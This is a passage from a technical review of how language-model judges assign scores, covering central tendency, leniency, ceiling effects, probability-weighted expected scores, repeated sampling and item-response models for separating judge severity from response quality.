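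The researchers then added 30 scored drawings to GPT-5's prompt, five for each score, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those that deserved a 0. The average error fell from 0.67 to 0.56 points.

Removing medical language from the prompt, to test whether it had made the model cautious, lowered accuracy on the best drawings to 5%. GPT-5's errors on 386 drawings from a Thai clinic also tended towards the middle of the scale.

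The effect on a binary decision depends on the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues counted scores of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so lowering a drawing's score from 5 to 4 didn't change its classification. With this cutoff, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 19% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, and Gemini wrongly flagged 72%.

### Performance ratings

People who rate employees often give too many middle and high scores. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested whether GPT-5 mini does the same. They first asked it to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on a scale from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). About 60% of the executives got a 3, "meets expectations", and almost none got a 1.

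Those ratings could be fair, since there is no agreed standard for how many executives met expectations. The researchers redefined the scores as fifths of the group, so that a 1 meant the worst 20%. GPT-5 mini put only 0.2% of the executives in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the second-lowest. Rating them in groups of five raised the share in the bottom fifth only to 0.8%. Range restriction can't explain this result, because a fifth of any group is in its bottom fifth, however good the group is.

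In a second experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote job applications at five levels of quality, and a separate run of the model rated them without being told the intended level. On the scale with ordinary labels, applications meant to be in the worst group mostly got a 2 or 3. The model may have rated them leniently, or it may have failed to write truly bad applications. When it rated five applications together and sorted them into fifths, it put roughly 20% in each category. Rating in groups lowered the average in this experiment, although it had raised it for the executives.

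The third experiment had an objective standard. Workers had typed out the text in 100 images, spread over ten pages. GPT-5 mini received the number of images a worker had got right on one page, along with the average and spread for all workers. On the labelled scale, it still gave 56.5% of workers the middle score. On the scale of fifths, central tendency and leniency both disappeared, although it rated each worker separately. The model could apparently judge which workers were better, but a label such as "exceeds expectations" didn't specify how much better a worker had to be.

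The same experiment shows that a narrow spread of scores can be correct. Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5 mini to estimate, from one page of a worker's answers, the percentage the worker got right across all ten pages. It gave about 25% to workers with one correct answer out of ten on that page, and about 67% to those with nine. A single page is weak evidence, so the best estimate lies between the page's score and the overall average of 42.5%. The model's ratings closely followed the best estimates. Human raters gave workers about 10 points more when the rating determined a bonus, while GPT-5 mini's ratings hardly changed.

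### Overrating search results

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues had four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) rate how relevant text passages were to search queries, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Depending on the model and dataset, the models rated 45% to 67% of passages higher than people had, and 5% to 12% lower. Their average ratings were 0.46 to 0.90 points higher than people's.

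Central tendency may account for part of what looks like leniency in this case. The judges often gave irrelevant passages a middle score but rarely the top one. Since people had scored most passages in these datasets as 0, a judge that avoided the ends of the scale would mostly make upward errors. The judges' ratings of passages that people scored 3 would help settle the question, because a judge with central tendency should mark many of those down.

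The judges also compared pairs of passages in both orders and could not call a tie. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 45% of pairs. When a judge picked the same winner both times, it agreed with the human ranking 85% to 93% of the time. Leniency can't be the whole problem, because a judge that only added a fixed amount to every score would still order the pairs correctly, and these judges often failed to detect a difference that people saw.

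Yu and colleagues also found that the judges overrated fewer passages when they scored each one from 0 to 3 than when they answered only "relevant" or "not relevant". The researchers converted the scores to binary labels by counting 2 and 3 as relevant. The longer scale included a "related" grade for passages that mention the topic without answering the query. For this task at least, converting a graded rating to a binary label worked better than asking for a binary label directly.

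### Favorite numbers and alignment training

In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced models' tendency to repeat certain scores to alignment training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions. They compared four older open models (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) before and after this training. The models rated translations, grammar corrections and the difficulty of words from 0 to 9, and the researchers averaged ten ratings per item. After alignment, translation and grammar scores often clustered around 8, even in datasets where the human scores were distributed quite differently.

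The researchers measured the pile-up using kurtosis, which is high when most values form a narrow peak and a few lie far from it. In their version, a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. For English-to-German translations, the kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.27 before alignment to 128.17 after it, while the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48.

The effect was less general than this example suggests. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar but in only 15 of 28 on translation, where it rose in all seven language pairs for Gemma and just one for Qwen. Low kurtosis also doesn't rule out that a judge overuses a few scores, because a judge that gives half the responses a 2 and the other half an 8 has the lowest possible kurtosis.

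Alignment still made the models better judges overall. The correlation between their scores and human scores rose in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons, probably because the unaligned models followed the instructions poorly.

Widening the scale had mixed effects. Going from 0–9 to 1–100 raised Gemma's correlation with human scores on English–German translation from 0.08 to 0.14, but hardly changed the other three models' results. On English grammar, it raised Mistral's correlation from 0.25 to 0.33 and lowered Qwen's from 0.37 to 0.30. The narrower 1–5 scale usually gave the lowest kurtosis, and on grammar it gave three of the four models their best or equal best correlation. Sato and colleagues recommend tuning the range for each model and task. Raising the temperature and reweighting the scores to resemble the human distribution both reduced the clustering of scores, but neither reliably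 made the ratings more accurate.

### Why some judges crowd the middle and others the top

Scoring habits vary with both the model and the task. GPT-5 avoided both ends of the scale when it scored clocks, GPT-5 mini gave executives the middle score, and several aligned models gave translations an 8 out of 9. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000. GPT-5 mini's habits also changed between rating executives and rating job applications.

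Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, found the same with five newer models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The models scored texts on 16 scales, and the researchers converted the scores to a common range, which they divided into thirds. For the political leaning of news sentences, 44% to 67% of scores fell in the middle third, depending on the scale. For the sentiment of film reviews, only 8% to 27% did, and most scores were clearly negative or positive.

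Many of the models' scores for political leaning fall in the middle, but this is only weak evidence of central tendency. The prompt told the models to give a neutral score when a sentence showed no clear leaning. Just 19% of the sentences had a human label in the middle, but those labels described the politics of the news outlet, and a left-wing outlet also publishes neutral sentences.

The choice of scale could move scores towards one end. On scales that allowed decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the most toxic third when the scale ran from a negative to a positive number, and 12% to 22% when it had no negative numbers. The models seem to have taken zero to mean "not toxic", the same misreading that raised toxicity scores in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test. Scores also clustered on whole numbers and midpoints when the models could use decimals.

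Detailed rubrics barely made scores more stable across scales, and extra reasoning helped only slightly. On average, changing one feature of the scale moved about 20% of texts into a different third. A test of a judge's scoring tendencies is therefore informative only if it uses the same task and scale as the intended application.

### False signs of bias at floors and ceilings

A ceiling effect occurs when responses already have the top score and can't be scored any higher. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Both can distort an audit of a judge's biases.

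Suppose a judge gives an answer an extra point for listing its sources, whichever model wrote it. An auditor adds sources to answers from two models, X and Y. X's answers go from 3 to 4, but Y's already had the maximum score of 5, so they stay there. The auditor might wrongly conclude that the judge rewards only X for listing sources.

A judge can also create a floor by rarely giving the lowest score. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them, compares each chatbot's scores in test conversations with its scores in control conversations. One judge's scores for the controls averaged 0.289. Another judge rarely gave a 0, and its scores for the controls averaged 1.207. If a control deserves a 0 and a test conversation deserves a 1, a judge that gives both a 1 hides the difference.

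The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. But in one set of 24 tests, 22 were statistically significant under the first judge and only 12 under the second. For two Claude models, the second judge's scores reversed the direction of the effect. The researchers therefore rely on the ranking of the chatbots and treat the sizes of the effects as specific to the first judge.

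General strictness can hide a bias in a similar way. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether judges favor their own medical answers, a GPT model called Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of its competitors', even though it scored them 0.75 points lower on a 0–5 scale than expected from the other judges' scores. The study bases its main analysis on ranks because they don't depend on how strict a judge is. Ranks computed from coarse scores still can't separate answers that all received a 5.

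An auditor can check for a ceiling effect by looking at responses whose scores have room to move in both directions. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) used this check when testing whether seeing an earlier score influences a judge. Scores tended to fall, and those that started near the top fell further, which is consistent with a ceiling effect. But 50 of the 60 results away from the ceiling were also negative, with an average drop of 0.227 points (95% interval 0.098 to 0.343), so the ceiling could not explain the whole effect.

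## Using the judge's probabilities over scores

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A judge about to give a score from 1 to 5 has a probability for each of the five scores, but the user normally sees only the most likely score or one drawn at random. The other probabilities are discarded, so the rating has already lost information before anyone makes it binary.

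One way to keep more of this information is to average the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. The result is called the expected score:

$$E = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s)$$

Here p(s) is the probability of score s, and the five probabilities add up to 1. In this invented example, a judge prints a 4 for two responses, J and K, but its probabilities favor K.

| Response | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Likeliest score | Expected score |
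|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |
| K | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.3 |

For J, the sum is 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.7. With a cutoff at 4, both printed scores pass, although the judge gave J a 35% probability of a failing score and K only 5%.

In practice, some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't scores, such as the first word of an explanation. Dividing each score's probability by the total for all the scores corrects for this. If K's five scores had a total probability of 0.85, skipping this step would give K about 3.66, lower than J's 3.7.

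### G-Eval

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used expected scores to rate summaries and dialogue because printed scores had two problems. One number, such as 3, often dominated the ratings, and judges gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. GPT-4's interface didn't provide probabilities at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 scores per summary and used their frequencies instead.

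On SummEval, weighting raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Weighting also lowered GPT-4's Kendall's tau from 0.446 to 0.418. The researchers argue that the unweighted tau was misleadingly high because whole-number scores produced many ties.

### The mean against the likeliest score

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two methods using GPT-4o and three small open models as judges, which scored responses from 1 to 9. A judge got one point for favoring the response that people preferred and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs, with and without a brief explanation before the score.

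| Judge | Format | Likeliest, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Likeliest, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Scores one response at a time | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | Scores two together | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | Picks the better of two | 88.4 | 88.6 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Scores one response at a time | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
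| Llama 3.1 8B | Scores two together | 71.7 | 72.1 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Picks the better of two | 68.9 | 74.2 | 58.9 | 68.6 |

When the judges scored one response at a time, most of the gain came from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's likeliest scores were tied in 17% of pairs, and the mean chose the right response in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half correct, this adds about 3.7 points, close to the actual gain of 4. On the remaining pairs, the mean and the likeliest score were about equally accurate.

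On a finer scale, from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied slightly more often (20% of pairs), probably because it kept giving the same few numbers. Using the mean instead, rounded to a whole number, left only 3% of pairs tied.

In pairwise judging, probabilities help when the order of the responses changes the verdict. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when B comes first. The two verdicts cancel out, but the average probability of 65% still favors A. In one test with Llama, where the judge could also declare a tie, combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

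The researchers tested listwise judging only with GPT-4o, and the two methods were about equally accurate. When GPT-4o ranked the responses directly, the mean was 86.4% accurate on one benchmark, compared with 86.1% for the other method, and slightly less accurate than the other method on the remaining two. The mean expressed uncertainty better, with a lower squared error on all three benchmarks.

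### What happens when the judge reasons first

Reasoning before scoring narrows the judge's probability distribution over scores. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, the distribution's standard deviation was about 0.8 points on the 9-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it. Across the four judges scoring single responses, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points when the mean of the distribution was used as the rating, but by only 1.4 when the most likely score was used.

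When a judge reasons before scoring, its probabilities reflect only the argument it happened to write. Suppose half of the arguments it might write lead to a 3 and half to a 5. Once it has written one that leads to a 3, it will put nearly all of the probability on 3, although a second run could easily give a 5.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. After one round of reasoning and answering, a model's probability for its next answer was close to 100%. In another test, answers that came up more often in the reasoning tended to get higher probabilities, even when they were wrong.

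Reasoning can still help judges. The small models usually needed it to pick the better of two responses. Without it, the mean accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried only one reasoning prompt per format, and their judges wrote brief explanations, unlike newer models that reason at length.

### Inconsistent ratings and comparisons

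*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) attributes two kinds of inconsistency partly to lost information. In the first, a judge's ratings conflict with its direct comparisons. In the second, its comparisons aren't transitive. Both definitions also cover ties. Ratings conflict with comparisons if the judge rates A and B equally but prefers one, or rates them differently but calls them a tie. Comparisons are also inconsistent if the judge calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but not A and C.

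They proved that two different distributions can have the same most likely score but different expected scores. Their proof puts most of the probability on one score and the rest on another. For example, if a judge assigns a probability of 0.9 to a score of 4 and 0.1 to a score of 5, the expected score is 4.1. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the expected score is 4.4, but the printed score is 4 in both cases.

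The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common or that the difference reflects real quality. Expected scores also lose information. For example, a judge that is certain of a 3 and one split evenly between 1 and 5 both give an expected score of 3.

TrustJudge asks the judge for a score on a 100-point scale, uses the judge's probabilities to calculate the expected score, and converts it to the original scale. For comparisons, it adds up the probability of each outcome (win, tie or loss) across both orders of the responses and picks the outcome with the highest total. The table shows the percentage of response pairs with a rating conflict and the percentage of five-response sets with inconsistent comparisons.

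| Judge | Conflicts, printed scores | Conflicts, G-Eval | Conflicts, TrustJudge | Inconsistent sets, printed verdicts | Inconsistent sets, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 54.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 | 37.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3 | 15.8 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 24.3 | 6.0 |

Most of the reduction in rating conflicts came from weighting scores by their probability, which G-Eval already did. Some of the reduction follows from how conflicts are defined, because equal ratings count as conflicting with any preference and expected scores are rarely equal.

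Ties also caused most of the inconsistent sets, partly because the standard method recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave different results. These ties aren't necessarily mistakes, because A and B may be too close to tell apart, and so may B and C, while A and C differ enough to notice.

Accuracy improved less than consistency. The share of pairs that the judges ordered correctly rose by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points. On the 5-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the human-checked rating than the printed score was in only 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge.

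Wang, Song and colleagues also used the scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. A Llama 3.1 8B model won 24.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on pairs chosen with TrustJudge's scores, and 20.9% when trained on pairs chosen with printed 5-point scores. Better scores can therefore help even if training keeps only the winner and loser of each pair, although this test changed both the scale and the weighting, so their separate effects are unknown.

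### Crowded scores and internal signals

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Even among the most consistent judges, 20% to 30% of ratings differed from the most frequent rating for that response, and among the least consistent, 50% to 60% did.

The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. On a 1–10 scale, some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 even to responses that GPT-4 had rejected in favor of another. Llama 3 70B gave the preferred and rejected responses the same score in about 42% of pairs on a 1–5 scale and 27% on a 1–10 scale.

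The researchers tested three alternatives to printed scores. The first was the expected score. The second was the probability the judge gave to "yes" when asked whether the response was good. The third was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The table shows how often each method rated the preferred response higher, averaged over ten benchmarks. For printed scores, the researchers broke ties at random.

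| Judge | Printed 1–10 score | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Expected scores worked best for the two largest judges but failed for two others. Prometheus didn't follow the prompt to give only a number, so its probabilities where the number should have been were useless. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen's poor result to badly calibrated probabilities. The probes worked for both models. They did about as well when the researchers trained them without quality labels, using answers from strong models as good examples and answers from weak models as bad ones. But probes require access to the judge's internals, which commercial interfaces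 don't provide.

Expected scores had less of an advantage over printed scores at matching individual ratings from people or GPT-4. Their average correlation with those ratings was 0.60 for Llama and 0.64 for Selene, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for printed scores. The probability of "yes" correlated less strongly, at 0.53 and 0.52, because it was usually close to 0 or 1.

The benefit was larger for ranking many answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared each judge's ranking of answers from 22 models with GPT-5 mini's ranking. Using expected scores raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene, but lowered it from 0.40 to −0.15 for Qwen. Because the reference ranking came from another model, a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement with people.

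### Weighting or repeated sampling

Users who can't see the probabilities can run the judge several times and average the printed scores. If the judge doesn't reason before scoring and the sampling settings leave its probabilities unchanged, this average approaches the expected score as the number of runs grows.

In the example of J and K, one rating of each would put K ahead 54% of the time, tie them 40% and put J ahead 6%. Averaging eight ratings of each would put K ahead about 97% of the time. Reading the probabilities immediately gives the mean ratings, 3.7 for J and 4.3 for K, with no sampling error.

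*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested how often GPT-5.4 gave the best of four responses the highest score. Averaging eight sampled ratings instead of using one raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and reduced ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. Ties counted as errors, so breaking them probably explains much of the gain. Eight ratings cost five times as much as one, but three gave most of the improvement. Eight ratings from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% accuracy for 1.2 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 rating.

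*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) found that the mean of five sampled scores correlated better with human ratings than their median, the most frequent score among them, or the judge's single likeliest score. This held whether or not the judge reasoned first.

Repeated sampling can be worth the extra computation for a judge that reasons, because each run can produce a different argument and the average takes into account the different arguments the judge might produce. A user with access to the probabilities can combine the methods by averaging the expected scores from several runs.

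### Limits of expected scores

Many interfaces hide the probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user lists "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" as the expected error message for the GPT-5 series (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the probabilities were available with reasoning turned off, but disappeared when the output had to follow a fixed data format.

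Even when an interface provides probabilities, it may not provide them for every score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) mentions a commercial interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. That is enough for a 1–5 scale but may not be for a 0–100 scale, such as the one *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses to rate how well responses align with human values. Some models also write 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0", so the probability of "1" as the first token covers both scores.

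Like any average, an expected score treats the steps of the scale as equal. If a judge is split evenly between 3 and 5 for one response and certain of a 4 for another, both responses have an expected score of 4. But if the step from 4 to 5 is twice as large an improvement in quality as the step from 3 to 4, the first response is better on average. A user who only needs to know whether a response passes can avoid this assumption by adding up the probabilities of the passing scores.

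A precise score can still be wrong. If a judge is confidently too lenient, its expected score will be too high, and repeated sampling will only give a steadier estimate of that wrong score. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the rating scale alone could shift a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points, far more than the differences that show up only in the decimals.

Combining several judges doesn't necessarily remove such errors. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James et al., 2026) combined the scores of six small judges and found that expected scores had a rank correlation of 0.310 with human ratings, compared with 0.263 for printed scores. But the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78 with one another, so much of the error remained after combining them.

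## Separating judge severity from response quality

A 3 from a strict judge may mean the same as a 4 from a lenient one, and neither expected scores nor repeated sampling corrects the difference. Human examiners in education also differ in severity, and psychologists there developed statistical models that estimate each response's quality and each rater's severity together. Researchers now apply two of these models, the graded response model and the many-facet Rasch model, to AI judges.

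### The graded response model

Fumiko Samejima published the graded response model in 1969. As in the earlier example of responses A to D, thresholds divide latent quality into scores, but the model adds random error, so the same response can get different scores. The probability that a judge gives a response a score of k or higher is

$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b_k)}}$$

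Here θ is the latent quality of the response. Each $b_k$ is a category threshold, the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of at least k. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the judge separates responses on either side of a threshold, and it is low for a judge that makes large random errors. The probability of an exact score is the difference between two of these "at least k" probabilities. For example, the chance of a 4 is the chance of at least a 4 minus the chance of a 5.

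Response C in the earlier example had a quality of 0.6, just above the threshold of 0.5 for a 4. With a discrimination of 2, it has only a 41% chance of getting a 4, a 35% chance of a 3 and a 14% chance of a 5. With a discrimination of 10, it has a 73% chance of a 4 and a 27% chance of a 3.

This formula represents a strict judge with high thresholds rather than a separate severity term. Because each threshold can move independently, the model can also describe central tendency, in which the outermost thresholds are so far out that few responses fall beyond them.

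### The many-facet Rasch model

The basic Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, predicts answers on a test from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. As Eckes (2009) explains in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, many-facet versions add further variables, such as raters, scoring criteria and tasks. A common version compares the chances of two neighboring scores:

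$$\log \frac{P(\text{score} = k)}{P(\text{score} = k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - s_j - \tau_k$$

Response n has quality $\theta_n$, criterion i has difficulty $\delta_i$, and judge j has severity $s_j$. A criterion's difficulty is high if responses rarely score well on it. The threshold $\tau_k$ applies to the step from a score of k−1 to a score of k, and is the same for all judges. Raising a judge's severity by 1 divides the odds that the judge gives a k rather than a k−1 by about 2.7, at every step of the scale.

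Suppose two judges score the same average response, with a quality of 0, on a criterion with a difficulty of 0. The thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The formula gives these chances for each score:

| Judge | Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 3.9 |
| Strict | +1 | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 2.1 |

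The lenient judge will most likely give the response a 4, and the strict judge a 2. If passing requires at least a 4, the response has a 68% chance of passing with the lenient judge and a 6% chance with the strict one.

A single score of 2 could mean a weak response or a strict judge. If two judges score the same hundred responses and one consistently gives lower scores, the statistical model attributes that gap to severity and the differences between responses to quality. If the judges score entirely different responses, with nothing to link the two sets, a gap between their scores may only mean that one judge received worse responses.

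Severity also needs a zero point, such as the average judge or a group of human raters. If the average judge defines zero, leniency that all the judges share doesn't show up in the severity estimates.

### What the models assume

Both models assume the responses differ in a single kind of quality and that a judge's errors on different ratings are unrelated. A judge that makes the same mistake every time breaks the second assumption. If all the ratings come from judges that favor long answers, the models will treat length as part of quality.

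The many-facet model above also assumes that each judge is equally strict with every response and criterion, that all judges share the same thresholds, and that they discriminate equally well. Researchers can relax these assumptions by adding terms, such as a separate severity for each judge on each criterion. The graded response model can give every judge its own thresholds and discrimination, but estimating them takes more data.

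Neither model provides much information about scores that a judge never gives. Suppose a judge gives only 3s, 4s and 5s. Its thresholds for a 2 and a 3 are probably below the quality of nearly all the responses, but the ratings don't show how far below. A graded response model fitted to the ratings alone would push both thresholds down without limit. Prior assumptions about plausible values can prevent this, but then those assumptions largely determine the estimates. The many-facet model takes these thresholds from the other judges instead, which may make a habit of never giving low scores look like general leniency.

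*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* fits thresholds only for the scores a judge uses, so a judge that uses five scores has four thresholds and one that uses three has two. Because these thresholds aren't comparable, the paper compares the judges' estimates of latent quality instead.

Separating severity from quality doesn't restore distinctions missing from the ratings. If a judge gives ten responses a 3 under every version of the prompt, all ten get about the same estimated quality. Comparing judges' quality estimates also hides how lenient each judge is overall, because each judge's estimates are centered near zero and its leniency ends up in the thresholds.

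### Seven judges and four versions of each prompt

The same researchers tested seven judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models. Each judge scored the responses with four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with five words replaced by synonyms. For each judge, the statistical model estimated thresholds and a discrimination for every prompt version, but only one latent quality for each response, shared across the versions.

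Their measure of prompt consistency is based on how much latent quality varies among responses with the same score. For each of the four prompts, they calculate this variance at each score and average the results. They then divide the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean, and accept values up to 0.10. This measure can miss a change in severity. If typos lowered every score by one point, and no response was already at the bottom of the scale, the same responses would still share a score and the measure would be a perfect 0.

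Marginal reliability compares the variance of the estimated qualities with their uncertainty:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the estimates}}{\text{variance of the estimates} + \text{average squared uncertainty}}$$

The researchers take values below 0.7, the conventional minimum, as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* objects that the value also depends on how much the responses differ.

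| Task | Criteria | Scale | Marginal reliability, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | Relevance, fluency, coherence | 1–5 | 0.81–0.94 |
| SummEval | Consistency with the source | 1–5 | 0.55–0.91 |
| TopicalChat (dialogue) | Naturalness, coherence, engagingness | 1–3 | 0.57–0.87 |
| TopicalChat | Use of a given fact | 0–1 | 0.70–0.73 |
| TopicalChat | Understandability | 0–1 | 0.34–0.53 |
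| HelpSteer2 (chatbot answers) | Five criteria | 1–5 | 0.40–0.89 |
| VIEScore (generated images) | Match to the prompt, visual quality | 0–10 | 0.80–0.96 |

No judge met both standards on every criterion. The low reliability for understandability may be partly due to its two-point scale, but the other two-point criterion was more reliable. If nearly all the dialogue responses were understandable, judges had little variation to detect.

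The image judges had high reliability, but their prompt consistency was poor (0.16 to 1.32), and their scores were almost uncorrelated with human scores. Their estimates were stable but apparently didn't measure what people meant by quality.

The researchers also had the judges score three of the dialogue criteria on longer scales. The table shows the range of marginal reliability across the seven judges.

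| Criterion | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.57–0.87 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.81–0.95 |
| Coherence | 0.79–0.86 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.87–0.97 |
| Engagingness | 0.70–0.87 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.92–0.96 |

Going from a 3-point scale to a 5-point scale raised reliability in all 21 combinations of judge and criterion. Going from five points to seven raised it in 13 and lowered it in six. These gains don't show closer agreement with people, because more categories let the model place each response more precisely even if the judge repeats the same mistake under every prompt. The 3-point prompt in the paper's appendix mentions a scale of 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 3 in another. If the judges received that prompt, the contradiction may have lowered the 3-point results.

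More detailed definitions and step-by-step reasoning often improved prompt consistency, but they had little effect on reliability.

### Twelve judges scoring essays

*LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint from August 2026, applied the many-facet model to 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 were English essays from a 2012 scoring competition called ASAP. Twelve judges from four providers scored each Portuguese essay three times, with total scores ranging from 0 to 1,000. One judge became unavailable during the study, so only 11 scored the English essays. The author registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

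The table shows five of the twelve judges on the Portuguese essays. The typical error is the root mean square difference between the judge's average over three runs and the human score.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
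| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

Despite the 219-point gap between the strictest and most lenient judges, all twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation ignores any constant amount that a judge adds or subtracts. Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, but its scores were typically further from the human score than those of Nova 2 Lite.

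Differences in severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the judges' scores, disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%, and differences between repeated runs for 7.8%. Correcting for severity can't remove the disagreements about particular essays.

On the English essays, the strictest and most lenient of the eleven judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Eleven judges will usually have a wider range than two people, but the judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large as the human raters'. But Eckes's *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* found that human raters of a German language test differed strongly in severity, though they were fairly consistent in their own ratings.

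Severity sometimes varied with the quality of the response. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below it. Errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern, as they can exaggerate central tendency.

To reduce this problem, the author grouped the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the range of scores on two of the four essay sets, but not on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth. Adding the same number of points to every score would therefore correct some sets better than others.

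The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites where students submit practice essays for correction. The dataset gives one set of scores per essay and doesn't identify the raters, so it is unclear how strict they were or how well they agreed. The 219-point gap between judges doesn't depend on the human scores, but the claim that a particular judge is stricter than people does. Errors in the human scores also lower their correlations with the judges' scores. On the English essays, the best judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 with one trained rater, while the two trained raters had correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 with each other.

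Correcting for severity did not clearly change which judges agreed best with people. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, well within the range chance would produce. The test could detect only reversals larger than about 0.11, so it doesn't rule out smaller ones.

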